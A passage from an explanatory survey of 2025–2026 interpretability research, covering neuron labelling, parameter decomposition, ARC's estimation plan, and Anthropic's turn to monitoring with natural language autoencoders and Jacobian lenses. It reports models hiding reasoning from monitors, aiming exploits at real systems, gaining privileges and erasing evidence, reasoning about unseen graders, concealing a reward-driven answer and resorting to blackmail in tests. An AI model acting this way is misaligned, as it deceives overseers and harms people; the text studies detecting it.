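Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so both could be true. Cammarata counts the neurons whose function someone can describe. Hilton is asking how much of the model's behaviour anyone can account for, and labelling every neuron wouldn't answer that, just as knowing every word in a contract doesn't tell people what they have agreed to. Charbel-Raphaël had made this objection to lists of features in 2023. Researchers at Transluce, the group behind the 200-neuron agreement circuit, have also said that circuits of neurons weren't enough for complex behaviour. Cammarata accepts that nobody knows how much combinations of neurons matter,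 and has complained that some readers took the claims too far.

testingthewaters liked the detail of Goodfire's work but pointed out that outsiders can't check whether it applies to the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret. The blogger also measured it against the field's original hope of anticipating problems before they appear. A description built from the texts that excite a neuron is naturally weakest on text unlike anything in the collection.

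There is also older evidence against explaining networks through their neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, as ways of explaining AlexNet, an early image network. The principal components captured more of what the network does and made more sense to people. Cammarata would presumably answer that AlexNet is another old design with messy neurons, and the InceptionV1 experiments give that answer some support.

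Whichever side is right about neurons, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network represents two features along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and the layer stores no more features than it has dimensions. Evidence about how polysemantic neurons are therefore can't settle whether a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

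Goodfire stood to gain from the excitement. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That incentive makes replications by outsiders like inneratom-ai more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

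### Splitting up the weights

Neurons and SAE features are both parts of a network's activations. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead, to address the complaint that SAE dictionaries describe activations rather than mechanisms.

In January 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Sharkey and two colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. They write a network's weights as a sum of components, each with as many parameters as the whole network but ideally simple. For each input, they use gradients to estimate which few components matter, run the network with only those, and train the components so that the output stays the same. The method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, but it was slow, since every component takes as much memory as the original network, and very sensitive to its settings.

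Its stochastic successor is what Goodfire lists as *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, from June 2025. It uses much smaller pieces:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction.
2. Train a small extra network to give every piece an importance between 0 and 1 for each input.
3. Multiply each piece by a random number between its importance and 1. An unimportant piece can then end up anywhere from fully off to fully on.
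4. Require the output to stay the same, and penalise high importance so that the method calls as few pieces important as it can.

The random numbers are a tougher test than switching pieces off, because a piece that doesn't matter shouldn't matter at half strength either.

A layer that turns two inputs (*a*, *b*) into (*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*) illustrates how the method selects a split. One possible split has pieces that give (*a*, *a*) and (*b*, −*b*). Another has pieces that give (*a* + *b*, 0) and (0, *a* − *b*). Both pairs add up to exactly the same weights. If only one of *a* and *b* is ever nonzero at a time, the first split needs only one piece at a time and the second needs both, so the method selects the first. If *a* and *b* are always equal or opposite, it selects the second, which then needs only one piece at a time.

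The network's weights are identical in the two cases, so the "parts" depend on the data as well as the network. Critics had complained of the same dependence in SAEs. It may be unavoidable, since it is hard to call something a mechanism if no data ever activates it, but it makes the choice of data part of the explanation.

Goodfire's later version, VPD, works on language models. Linsefors reports that it finds fewer live pieces in the MLPs than there are MLP neurons. This supports the people who went back to neurons, because a method that looks for separate mechanisms should have needed more pieces if the MLPs were doing many more things than they have neurons. The count isn't decisive, since a method that penalises the use of pieces may merge or lose small ones.

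### Features with a shape

On 7 May 2026 Goodfire announced a series of posts on what it calls neural geometry, with the slogan that networks "think in shapes". The usual view assumes that each feature is a single number and that each has a single direction, two assumptions that are easy to confuse. Researchers working on geometry instead use small subspaces of several dimensions as their units, and study the curves and surfaces that activations form within them.

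*Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes a vision model's feature for rabbits that spans a few dimensions, with ears in one region and faces in another. An ordinary SAE would tend to split it into separate features that seem unrelated. Goodfire also animated the activations for a walking wolf, which move as the wolf does. This suggests that one subspace represents the animal, its parts and their position.

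Steering is a better test of the programme's success than an animation. If the activations for some quantity lie on a curve, moving along the curve should change the model's behaviour more cleanly than moving in a straight line. Suppose a model places the days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1, and someone wants to steer it from Monday to Thursday. Halfway along the straight line, the vector has a length of only 0.22, unlike the vector for any real day. Moving round the circle keeps the length at 1 and passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

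Sarfati and colleagues at Goodfire studied steering of this kind in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which examines how a language model represents its estimates of what is likely. An outside researcher who set out to reproduce the work, in *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, saw it as a generalisation of the older idea that features are directions, which seems right. Straight directions have made simple probes very powerful, so the extra complexity of a curved description is justified only if it works on tasks where a straight one fails.

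In the interview, Balsam predicts that researchers will use several units of analysis rather than one, with subspaces for the residual stream, neurons for the MLPs and parameter decomposition for attention. The forecast is convenient for a company that works on all three, but it also fits the evidence so far. The good results about neurons concern MLPs and don't explain what determines where attention heads attend.

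### Beating a sample

The researchers in these three programmes all want an explanation that a person can read, but the Alignment Research Center is willing to do without one. In June 2026 it set out a plan to study all of a network's weights and estimate from them what the network will do. The plan will succeed if these estimates have a smaller error than estimates made by running the network on samples with the same amount of compute.

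The smallest possible case is one ReLU neuron whose input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Estimating its average activation by sampling takes about 21,000 random inputs to bring the typical error down to 1%. Calculus gives the exact answer, 1/√(2π) or about 0.399, without any sampling.

Exact formulas soon become unusable in a network with many layers. The Center instead carries a summary of the activations from layer to layer, such as their averages and how they vary together, and treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to. Training puts a great deal of structure into the weights, and the estimate will be wrong wherever the summary omits structure that matters. A method that consistently outperforms sampling must therefore have captured much of what the weights do, even if nobody can describe it.

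The safety argument concerns behaviour too rare for testing to find. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of catching it. A calculation from the weights could in principle estimate that risk without anyone having to observe the event. In early work from 2024, Gabriel Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small transformers. A method that extrapolated from the model's activations beat plain sampling, but sampling that concentrated on inputs likely to produce the output beat both.

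David Matolcsi criticised the Center's earlier agenda in a series of posts in 2025. That agenda called for a formal explanation of why a model behaves as it does, which the Center wanted to use to estimate rare risks and to notice when a model acts for an unusual reason. Matolcsi doubted that such explanations could be found with reasonable effort. A model often succeeds because of regularities in the world, which may have no explanation in its weights. Explaining why the model's predictions come true may then require explaining the data too, which is a far bigger job.

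Matolcsi also saw problems in using an explanation once the Center had one. A model can encounter new situations for innocent reasons, so a new mechanism isn't necessarily a sign of danger. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe, developers have to specify which situations the model might face and what would count as catastrophic, and a treacherous model might misbehave only in a situation they left out.

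The comparison with sampling answers part of the complaint about computation, because it sets a limit in advance and the Center can test on small networks whether its estimates stay within it. It doesn't help with choosing which situations to examine, because an estimator can be extremely accurate on the inputs that developers describe and still give no warning about an input they left out that triggers different behaviour in the model.

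## 2026: Anthropic moves its interpretability team to present-day safety work

Anthropic's interpretability team had led the field's best-known attempt to understand neural networks fully, by breaking a network into interpretable components and describing how they interact to produce behaviour. By late 2026 the team was spending much of its time on misbehaviour that had already happened, and on 3 December it published new priorities to match. Lindsey, who wrote the update, reports that priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now focuses more on work that is likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

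### Why the priorities changed

Anthropic moved the team to present-day safety work partly because it increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, to catch it during training and use, and to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

Monitoring had also become harder. Developers mostly monitor a model by reading its output and written reasoning, which Lindsey calls black-box methods. These work only if the model writes down the thinking that matters. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

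The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, had reached a similar view a day earlier. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. AISI's report is useful support because a company's interpretability team has an interest in saying that other methods are failing. The weakening also affects DeepMind's advice to try the easiest methods first, since reading the model's reasoning was one of them.

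Lindsey's team also helped to investigate incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, or had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. One incident happened during AISI's testing. Understanding these cases often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context drove the decision. The team also has to explain its findings to the public, including people with no background in interpretability. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an assessment of the cybersecurity incidents and an October report on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use.

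Lindsey's remaining reason is generalisation, meaning how lessons from training carry over to situations that training didn't cover. In the 2025 auditing game, for instance, the model also exploited five quirks that its training hadn't rewarded.

### What the team works on now

The update lists two applied directions: monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues its basic science of model cognition and generalisation.

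Sina's commentary on the update, *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), reports Anthropic as saying that white-box monitoring, which inspects activations directly, isn't yet reliable enough to be the main defence, though it can catch some problems that black-box monitoring misses. To find a root cause, researchers change the context, sample the model's response again, examine its activations and try to locate the parts of the network involved. AI research agents have made some early progress on the last step. The first two steps don't require access to a model's internals, so the team's work, like DeepMind's, now extends beyond mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense.

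Locating the parts involved is hard even with a good dictionary. In the May edition of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both fire on the word "green" and both seem to promote it. When a model is asked the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature feeds into later features for web colour codes, and suppressing it does change the answer when the model is asked for the code for green.

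They therefore tried to predict a feature's effect from the later features it connects to. They assembled ten groups of similar-looking features, each with only one that could change the model's answer, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the usual descriptions scored 0.446, only slightly better than guessing. Adding the later features improved this to 0.355. The gain is small, but the team has already used the method in an audit to pick out, from several features related to desperation, one whose connections suggested acting on the feeling. It was the only candidate that made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test.

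### Asking questions of an activation

An investigator with a worrying transcript would rather read an explanation in plain language than a list of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves" and need trained researchers to interpret them.

Activation oracles were an earlier attempt at a more readable tool. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activation as input and answers questions about it, such as whether the activation represents the conversation as a test. Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answer. For instance, they might tell a model to talk about quantum mechanics, save an activation from the conversation, and train the oracle to output "quantum mechanics" when asked what the model was about to discuss.

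The reliance on known answers is also the method's weakness. Nobody has activations labelled with a model's secret intentions, so an oracle must generalise from easy cases to the ones that matter. The question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian may say yes because that is plausible.

### From activation to English and back

Natural language autoencoders avoid both problems by doing without questions or labelled answers. The method comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published by Anthropic in May. It keeps the SAE's idea of compressing an activation and rebuilding it, but the compressed form is a passage of English. It involves two trained models:

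1. The verbalizer begins as a copy of the model under study. Researchers insert an activation *h* into its prompt where a token's vector would normally go, and it writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor begins as another copy, cut off at the layer that *h* came from. It reads only the description and produces a vector *ĥ*.
3. Training adjusts both models to make the average squared distance between the two vectors small:

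*L* = E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

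This objective doesn't reward readable English or true statements. The two models could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original style. To check for a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

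### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and still did so when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka". They suggested that the model kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is the most convincing case in the paper because the descriptions led to a finding that people could check without trusting the descriptions.

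In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 before calling the tool. Words about deception appeared only when it gave the number, and the researchers took this as a sign that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to mislead anyone. An attribution graph confirmed that the model had calculated the answer early and relied on that result more than on the tool's.

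The descriptions can also be used to steer the model. Researchers told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. They took the description of an activation that encoded the reward, changed "reward" to "penalty", passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. This produced odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the description had apparently captured something the model used to choose its answer. A similar attempt to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

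In the audit, the researchers also looked for unstated evaluation awareness. For each transcript, they read descriptions at 50 random points in the response and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure also changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness.

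Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages mean little. If a description wrongly mentions a test 0.1% of the time, and the errors are independent, reading 50 descriptions per transcript gives a false alarm in about 5% of transcripts. At an error rate of 1%, this rises to 39%. On the blackmail test, the method detected less awareness than was explicit in the model's output, because the 50 points often missed the relevant passage.

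A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might work this out only when asked, or might lie. Both concerns are reasonable, but they are reasons to compare the two methods, and the comparison should also include a linear probe.

### A planted goal without the training data

The 2025 auditing game did not settle how much interpretability tools helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with AI agents as auditors, which let them run the same investigation many times with different tools. The target was again a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models. An agent won if its report showed that the model knew of these as documented biases.

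Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find this root cause without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. A typical successful agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found one that identified the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in either case. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

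This is much better evidence than the original game, although the test favoured the method. The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of another autoencoder, trained at a later layer, mentioned individual quirks but never the reward model. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use.

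The verbalizer also began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had the same knowledge of the fictional research paper that had taught the model about the biases. It may partly have been recalling this knowledge rather than reading the activation. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to discover the hidden goal, but it seriously weakens any claim that the model was thinking about the goal at that moment.

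Simple search was still hard to beat where it was possible. Agents that could search only the pretraining data found the planted documents there almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing.

### Invented details

The verbalizer often makes false claims about the model's input text, and further training doesn't reduce them much. Given a passage on Korean historical records, it named a source from the right dynasty that the passage didn't mention. To find out why these claims persist, the researchers deleted single claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it most, but deleting false claims about a related subject worsened it more than deleting irrelevant ones. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle evidently still makes the reconstruction more accurate, so the verbalizer gets some reward for it.

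*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) points out that the FVE compares vectors, not claims. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of a description is true.

Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for broad themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They found that both habits help with claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Auditors care about claims about a model's beliefs, which nobody can check in the same way. The safest use is therefore the one in the Russian case, where a description supplied a hypothesis and other evidence confirmed it.

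A verbalizer might also be guessing the nearby text and rewriting it, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion. In one experiment, the researchers took four models and trained copies of each to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They then applied each original model's verbalizer to the altered copies, and it named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizer couldn't have copied the word from the text, because it wasn't there, but it might have guessed it from the hints. The result also suggests that auditors may not need to train a new verbalizer for every version of a model.

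By November, such audits were common. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to gain computer privileges it didn't have, then removed the evidence. The autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned. The paper also changes how the autoencoders are trained, to discourage unsupported claims, and averages activations over longer stretches of text so that covering a long transcript takes less computation.

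### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic introduced a simpler way of reading activations in July. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a calculation's output changes when each number in its input changes slightly. The Jacobian lens uses the part of the model that comes after a chosen layer as the calculation. Researchers compute its Jacobian at a large number of token positions and take the average:

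*J̄* = (1/*N*) Σₖ *Jₖ*

Multiplying an activation by *J̄* gives a rough estimate of what it would tend to make the model output, even if the model outputs something else this time. The lens shows this estimate as a list of words. An older tool, the logit lens, converts an activation from the middle of the network into words as though it came from the last layer, so it ignores what the remaining layers do.

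The July paper used the lens to study which contents a model can put into words. Its main finding, as summarised by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, is that Claude has a small, privileged set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. The paper calls this set a global workspace, after a theory of human cognition. Sina rightly warns that the resemblance doesn't show that Claude has the same kind of consciousness as people. The finding is encouraging for monitoring if harmful plans have to pass through the workspace, where a lens could read them, but less encouraging if automatic processing can do harm without the workspace.

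The original lens gives every position equal weight, even though some positions are very noisy. Suppose that at three-quarters of them a small push along some direction raises the score of the word "spider" by 2 units, and at the other quarter it appears to lower the score by 10. The average is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 10 = −1, so the lens would get the sign wrong. The October refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, called the J++ lens, sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and learns how much weight to give it. In practice the weights mostly discard the bad clusters, which in this example would change the average to 2. The J++ lens also uses a method for calculating Jacobians that comes from the R-lens, a variant co-authored by Nanda that gives clearer results in early layers.

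Ayonrinde and Lindsey tested whether the lens could recover the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, such as Texas in the Dallas example. The J++ lens found these steps more reliably than either earlier lens, though the researchers presented the result as preliminary. The lens's output is easier to trust than a verbalizer's in one respect, because a fixed table can't produce a made-up explanation. It is also less informative, because "grader" and "avoid" on a list of words could mean many things, and a verbalizer would at least give one interpretation.

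### Compared with DeepMind's change

Anthropic's update came a year and two days after Google DeepMind's. Both teams gave up full reverse-engineering as their main focus and turned to problems that safety researchers already have, including monitoring, evaluation awareness and explaining misbehaviour. Anthropic's team plans much less far ahead than DeepMind's, which looks about ten years ahead.

They had different reasons for the change. The DeepMind team had tested SAEs on practical tasks and been disappointed, whereas Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what models now do and what safety work now requires. The auditing benchmark is a more important part of Anthropic's case than the incidents, because the incidents can establish a need for better tools but not that the existing ones are adequate.

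Anthropic also puts more emphasis on basic science than DeepMind does. DeepMind's team studies the "psychology" of models too, but it wants exploratory projects to reach a measurable task or a testable prediction quickly. Anthropic lists the science of cognition and generalisation as a direction in its own right. Consistent with this, its interpretability team includes a "model psych" group, which Lindsey leads, according to the Niskanen Center interview *AI Psychology with Jack Lindsey*. The global workspace paper is an example of work this approach allows. It addressed a scientific question, and its lens soon became a general tool, which Shone and Dunlap, for example, used in their study of neurons.

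### A first response and a dated goal

Sina's enthusiastic commentary, published five days after the update, describes the change as possibly an important shift in research on large models, from what they can do to why they do it and how to prove that they won't do anything dangerous. It also suggests that fully reverse-engineering a large network may be impossible in the near term, and argues that Anthropic is changing how basic research relates to its uses without giving up the research. The last point matches the update, but the talk of proof doesn't, because a team that won't yet rely on white-box monitoring as its main defence is a long way from proving a model safe.

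Anthropic's research plans can also be compared with the public commitments in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets company goals, many with target dates, and records changes to them. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic changed the target date for a group of "moonshot" research projects. Interpretability is part of a goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", which refers to the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In a 19 October status note, Anthropic reported that interpretability methods had become an important part of how it assesses alignment.

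That statement is modest beside Amodei's target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, and it is hard for an outsider to test. Anthropic's goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards was easier to judge. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had to build a system by 1 January 2027 that was at least as good at this as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It declared the goal complete in October, after the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. An equivalent test for interpretability might compare how many planted problems auditors find with and without the tools, as the benchmark in May had begun to do for one hidden goal.
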